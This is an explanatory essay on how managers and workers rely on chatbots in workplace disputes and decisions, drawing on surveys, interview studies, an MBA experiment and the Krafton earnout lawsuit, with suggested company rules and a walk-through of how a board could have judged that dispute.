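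In July, Fortune (2025) reported a survey by the careers site Resume Builder in which around 60% of managers relied on AI for decisions about the people who report to them. Of those managers, 66% used it to determine layoffs and 64% to determine dismissals, or about 40% and 38% of all the managers surveyed. The figures may not separate managers who asked ChatGPT whom to dismiss from those who asked it to draft a dismissal letter, and they don't show whether HR had advised something else.

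In an article that the technology site Futurism published in June 2026, a lawyer at a legal startup described a boss who made AI use compulsory, according to a summary by the Japanese site TechFeed. Staff had to talk to AI before meetings or before contacting the boss, who took failure to do so as evidence that they weren't serious about their work. The boss also left hiring and firing decisions to ChatGPT. Staff shared the company's ChatGPT accounts, so they could read the boss's conversations, and they began checking them to find out who was about to be fired or promoted.

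The company's direction changed with the conversations. One week the boss wanted to move into medical malpractice because medical error was supposedly the world's leading cause of death, though the leading cause is heart disease. The next week the company was to focus on bankruptcy. The lawyer's title and duties changed three times.

AInauten's *Bosses Are Becoming Obsessed With AI, Using It to Make Every Decision* notes that the accounts are anonymous. Futurism also had a strong incentive to choose the most extreme ones. The accounts spread quickly. Stenlund (2026) retold them for Swedish readers in *"AI-galna" chefer får anställda att säga upp sig*, and they also appear in the headline of IBTimes UK's *'ChatGPT Told Him Who To Hire And Fire'* (2026). These retellings add no evidence to the original article, by Goldman's reasoning about followers who repeat a guru.

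*Does your boss have AI brain?*, an article in a marketing newsletter, reports that a few marketers said they had left jobs partly because their bosses trusted AI over them. It describes AI as having become the "final approver" of their work. These accounts are closely relevant because the marketers are specialists whose managers judged their work with a chatbot's help. However, the accounts come only from the marketers, and nobody checked whether the chatbot's feedback was worse than the bosses' own would have been.

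People with the power to overrule specialists seem to be the most enthusiastic about AI. ELMO found that trust in AI nearly doubled among leaders, and executives in Charter's survey were more likely than workers to trust AI over a knowledgeable colleague. *Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026) describes an analysis of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers. People at director level and above wrote about AI most positively, and sales managers were positive by about two to one.

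People choose whether to post on Glassdoor, so its reviews are not a fair sample. But three different sources show the same pattern, which makes it fairly credible. Leaders may like AI because it suits their work, which involves a lot of reading and writing on subjects they don't know well. They are also less likely to have to respond when someone brings a printout of an AI's answer to dispute an expert's judgment.

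### Whether ChatGPT makes managers more controlling

A chatbot could change a manager's decision even when no specialist objects. *GenAI Tools and Decision-Making* (Geleilate and Humberd, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2024) describes an experiment in which MBA students imagined managing delivery drivers at Amazon. The company required drivers to use a phone app that tracked speeding, hard braking and phone use. The drivers found it intrusive and sometimes unfair, and many had been turning it off, so the company lacked data it needed for safety reports.

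Each student proposed three solutions. One group had to consult ChatGPT first, and the other had to rely on their own reflection and experience. Those who used ChatGPT were about twice as likely to propose solutions based on control, such as punishing drivers, adding cameras or encouraging drivers to report one another. The other group more often proposed listening to the drivers, negotiating with them or reassessing their workload.

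Students who used ChatGPT favoured control more than the comparison group did even when it had proposed more humane solutions, so its suggestions do not fully explain the difference. Geleilate and Humberd suggest that using ChatGPT put students in a detached, analytical frame of mind.

That explanation is possible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The comparison group consulted nothing, so the effect might come from consulting any outside source. A third group using a search engine or a management textbook would have helped settle this. The article gives neither the number of students nor the percentages behind "two times", which could mean a rise from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%. It also doesn't name the version of ChatGPT, and any version from 2024 or earlier is now very old.

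A controlling solution may also be the right one. If drivers are speeding, the company has a safety problem that a sympathetic conversation may not solve. But a manager who would once have asked HR about the drivers might have heard an objection to the cameras before buying them. If managers now ask ChatGPT instead, losing the conversation with HR could matter more than anything in the chatbot's reply.

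Managers may be more careful with AI in the fields they know best. For *Managerial Use of Generative AI*, a master's thesis at the University of Gothenburg, Wikner and Bårdén (2025) interviewed nine managers at the engineering consultancy Rejlers. Managers with strong expertise felt confident using AI because they could tell whether its answers were accurate, but their expertise also made them more critical of those answers. They readily handed over routine tasks but kept for themselves complex decisions that depended on relationships.

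Interviews with nine managers at one company can't show how common this is, but the explanation is consistent with IG Group's experiment, in which technologists struggled to judge drafts that marketing specialists could improve. An engineering manager who catches a chatbot's mistakes about bridges every week might know to distrust it on tax too, or might lack the knowledge to notice its mistakes there. The interviews don't show which is true. This matters because a challenger is by definition working outside their own field.

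### The time it takes to answer a long document

A manager can use AI to write a ten-page objection in a few minutes, while an accountant may need an afternoon to answer it. The evidence that this happens is indirect, since none of the following sources measured how long a specialist spent on a reply. HR professionals say that grievances written with AI are harder to resolve, and docket entries per self-represented lawsuit have risen by more than a third. Tangermann mentions the chief executive of a technology recruiting company who banned AI-written Slack messages after receiving so many from her staff.

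Whether it is worth an accountant's time to check challenges to their work depends on how much money the mistakes involve. Suppose the accountant takes two hours to check each challenge, at $100 an hour, and 20 in 100 challenges are right. Checking all 100 costs $20,000 and catches 20 mistakes, or $1,000 per mistake, provided the accountant recognises a mistake on seeing it. That is a low price for catching an error in a large tax return, but far too high for one in a $40 taxi receipt.

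Suppose challengers must first describe the dispute to a chatbot without revealing which side they are on, and drop any challenge it rejects. With the illustrative rates used earlier for a neutral prompt, 33 challenges remain, of which 17 are right. The accountant's time now costs $6,600, or about $390 per mistake found. The rule misses three mistakes, and finding them would mean checking the other 67 challenges for $13,400, or almost $4,500 per mistake. A company could therefore apply the rule to small expenses and allow every challenge when the stakes are high.

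The document's length hardly matters if the accountant can ask for the one point that would change the decision. A challenger who can't name that point probably hasn't understood the rest of the document.

### People who pass off a chatbot's judgment as their own

Employees who admit to using AI are trusted less, which gives them one reason to hide it. Interviews suggest that pride is another. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people in fields such as law, IT and human resources who used AI at work every week. The interviewees learned a good deal from colleagues who shared what they knew about the tools, but they also saw the ability to remove every trace of AI from a piece of work as proof of professional expertise. The better someone gets at hiding their AI use, the harder it is for colleagues to learn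 from them or to know when to discount what they say.

*The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) gives more detail about what people hide. It draws on a much larger set of interviews, 1,250 conversations of 10 to 15 minutes in which Anthropic's Claude asked professionals how they used AI. Van Nuenen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort the transcripts by what AI use could conceal from other people. They separated signs of who someone is, such as their writing style and whether they can stand behind a document, from signs of what they did, such as how much effort they put in and whether they were unsure.

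People often tried to protect the signs of who they were. The researchers counted 344 cases in which someone resisted concealing these signs, for example by rewriting an email in their own voice or checking a citation, and 464 in which someone concealed them or allowed them to be concealed. People rarely resisted the concealment of effort, attention and uncertainty. They did so in 50 cases, and created or allowed it in 822.

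Uncertainty matters most in a dispute, because whoever decides it needs to know how sure each side is. Hidden uncertainty appeared in 30.4% of the transcripts, and in 93.2% of those the person created or allowed it. But the 30.4% includes activities that could hide uncertainty even if the person never mentioned hiding anything. Only 11% of the cases, about 42 people out of 1,250, were explicit, so the study doesn't show that almost a third of professionals knowingly hide their doubts.

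The classification seems reasonably sound. Two people who sorted 50 of the transcripts by hand agreed with GPT-5.4 on about 84% of their judgments, although they agreed much less about whether people could stand behind their work. The interviewees came from online platforms that pay for small tasks, and they described themselves to a chatbot.

Some individual accounts are more useful than the counts. A software developer said developers on the team share their AI tools freely with one another but "completely hide it from management". Others also told peers about AI use they hid from supervisors or clients. If this is common, the senior person who decides a dispute often knows the least about where the arguments came from.

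Specialists hide their AI use too. One worker "had AI do all the work" on a database design and reported that colleagues now came to them for "domain knowledge". The worker had gained expert authority but may not have gained the knowledge. If such a specialist disagrees with a manager who used a chatbot, both could be relying on the same model, so whoever settles the dispute should ask both sides whether they used AI.

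The owner of a small handyman business realised that the firm's graphic designer was passing instructions to an AI. The owner never confronted the designer, but began writing requests as if prompting the AI directly and considered using it without her. The designer lost the client's respect without a chance to defend her work. A client who quietly stops asking for a specialist's judgment leaves no record, unlike an open dispute such as the one at Krafton.

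### What challengers gain

Most of these accounts come from specialists and employees who dislike what their bosses do with AI, so they leave out much of the case for challengers. A chatbot offers a cheap second opinion to someone who could never have paid for another accountant. It is also easier to approach. In ELMO's survey, 28% said they used AI partly because they didn't want to bother a colleague, and Resume Now reports that 57% cited fear of retaliation.

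A medical student in the interviews that Van Nuenen and colleagues analysed used OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, to ask "questions I'm too nervous to ask in real life" and to check a diagnosis and plan before presenting them to the senior doctor. Someone who has checked their reasoning may well find it easier to disagree with a senior. Van Nuenen and colleagues stress a drawback: the senior doctor no longer sees what the student doesn't know and so can't teach it. Whether the student's patients are better off depends on how often the tool catches a mistake, which the interview doesn't cover.

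Complaints are easier to find than good examples of chatbots catching errors. None of these surveys or interviews documents a confirmed case of an outsider's chatbot correcting a company's own specialist. The closest examples come from other settings, such as the patient in China whose chatbot suggested shingles when the first doctor hadn't, or the employee without a lawyer who won a dispute with Gilbarco's lawyers over access to her work with AI.

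Specialists tend to correct obvious mistakes quietly, so the shortage of office examples of successful challenges is weak evidence that challengers are usually wrong. To count these corrections, a company would have to log successful challenges, including small ones.

People may also make better challenges when someone knowledgeable might review them. Among the scientists in *The Fabricated Front*, people who took steps to be able to stand behind AI-assisted work outnumbered those who didn't by nine to one, compared with 1.2 to one in the general workforce. One scientist checked every reference because people "who know the subject" would review the application. Scientists may just be more careful than other workers, but a manager who expects the accountant to read the sources will probably read them first.

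### Rules that companies have tried

To guard against bad legal advice from chatbots, two lawyers at the firm Brown Rudnick recommend in a Bloomberg Government article that companies restrict employees from seeking or following AI-generated legal advice and send legal questions to in-house counsel. They also recommend that company lawyers review anything drafted with AI, and that employees keep confidential material out of outside systems. Lawyers benefit from such rules, but the one about confidential material makes sense after the *Heppner* ruling.

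A rule like this would help an employee who doesn't realise that a question is a legal one. It wouldn't have helped at Krafton, where Kim already had the legal team's answer and didn't like it. A rule meant to restrain a chief executive has to give someone else a say in the decision, for example by requiring the board's approval before the company acts against written legal advice.

Bans on AI-written messages have a different weakness, since they could teach people to disguise a chatbot's argument without making them understand it. Besides the recruiting company, Tangermann describes an anonymous chief executive who threatened to "fire the next person" who sent unedited ChatGPT text. Such a ban may well cut the volume of messages, which has some value. But managers recognise AI mostly by its style, which employees already know how to remove. One worker in *The Fabricated Front* edited AI-written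 reports and considered adding a grammatical mistake so colleagues would know a human was involved.

Van Nuenen and colleagues expect general rules on disclosing AI use to fail because people will make the required statement and keep hiding the rest. They think companies should instead specify which parts of the work a person has to do and who is entitled to check. In a dispute, a company could require the challenger to have read the rule they rely on and to explain it without the chatbot, which is harder to fake than a line saying "written with AI".

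Some decision-makers may prefer to require sources. Adavi's interviewees wanted them for unfamiliar suggestions, and a source lets the specialist go straight to the disputed paragraph. But people may trust a citation without opening it. In Chanda's experiment, physicians more often gave up a right answer when they thought the AI's citations supported its wrong answer. The rule should therefore require someone to read the source as well as list it.

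Canadian HR Reporter suggests that employers specify where AI advice isn't appropriate, such as on internal policies and employment law. A model is most likely to lack local facts in these areas. But employees may also have good reason to want an opinion on them from outside HR, so a complete ban would most harm people with a valid complaint.

None of these sources reports a test of whether any rule leads to better decisions. A company with many branches could run one fairly easily by introducing a rule in half of them, chosen at random. It would then compare how many challenges people brought, how many the specialists accepted, and how many decisions later had to be corrected between the two groups. Counting only the challenges would be misleading, because a rule that made people afraid to object would look like a success.

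### One dispute from challenge to decision

The Krafton dispute is a useful example because the contract, the advice on each side and the outcome are all public. Kim both challenged the legal team's advice and made the decision. Suppose instead that he had needed approval from Krafton's board before dismissing the studio's leaders, and that the directors wanted to choose fairly between his plan and the legal team's warning.

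Directors would first have to separate Kim's opinion of the earnout from the legal team's warning. Kim thought the earnout was a bad deal and told colleagues that "it just feels awful to be taken advantage of", as Information Age reports. He was entitled to that opinion, and lawyers have no special authority on whether a price was too high. The legal team's warning was about whether dismissing three people for cause would free Krafton from paying. A director could agree with Kim about the price and with the lawyers about the dismissals.

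The directors should have asked Kim for his whole conversation with ChatGPT. They would have seen that ChatGPT's first reply was close to the lawyers' view. Its later plan, according to Dhanawade and colleagues, included a "pressure and leverage package", talking points, and instructions to lock the studio out of the platform where it published its games. That plan was advice on how to fight, not a second legal opinion that Krafton would win. The directors would have needed to ask early, because Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted some of the relevant logs.

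Both sides should also point to the words in the contract that support them. The contract limited "cause" to felonies, intentional fraud or dishonesty, gross misconduct, and the wrongful disclosure of trade secrets or confidential information. A director with no legal training could read that list and ask Kim which of these the three leaders had done. Krafton's dismissal letters gave a single reason, that the leaders intended to release the game *Subnautica 2* too early. That reason is hard to fit under any of the headings, and Krafton had abandoned it by the trial.

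Krafton's own records weakened its argument at trial that the studio's two founders had secretly gone into semi-retirement. When the founders stepped back, they cut their salaries from nearly $400,000 to $100,000. The change was in Krafton's HR system, and its finance team had reviewed it. The directors could have learned from one call to HR that a claim of concealment was unlikely to succeed, but ChatGPT could have taken the pay cut into account only if someone had told it.

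The lawyers deserve hard questions too:

- How likely is it that a court would reject the dismissals, and what evidence would change that estimate?
- Does the contract offer any lawful way to pay less?
- Would the legal team take the blame for a lawsuit but not for an expensive earnout?

The last question matters because in-house lawyers may be more cautious than is good for the company. The contract offered very little on the second question. If one of the three left voluntarily, the revenue that counted toward the earnout fell by $1 million, a tiny amount compared with the projected payout of about $192 million. Krafton could still have asked the studio to renegotiate, and the lawyers' warning was not a reason to avoid asking.

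Before deciding, the directors should have considered which steps they could reverse. Krafton could end a negotiation at any time, but it couldn't unsend a dismissal letter. The court also refused to let Krafton rely on reasons it had known about but left out of the letter. Writing down the reasons and having the lawyers try to refute them would have exposed the problem while it was still easy to fix.

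Given these answers, the board should have let Kim negotiate and refused the dismissals. This is easier to say now that the court has ruled, and a board that met in June 2025 would have had less information. But the definition of cause and the HR records already existed, and the board could have checked them in less than a day.

Krafton instead spent a year in court. Fortune (2026) quotes the judge's finding that Kim had used a chatbot "to contrive a corporate 'takeover' strategy", so the conversations he had relied on became evidence against his company. The March ruling left damages for later, and The Next Web (2026) reported on July 1 that the two sides had settled. Wilson reports in *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit* that the studio's chief executive, Ted Gill, stepped down again as part of the agreement, and that the game's developers will receive much larger bonuses.
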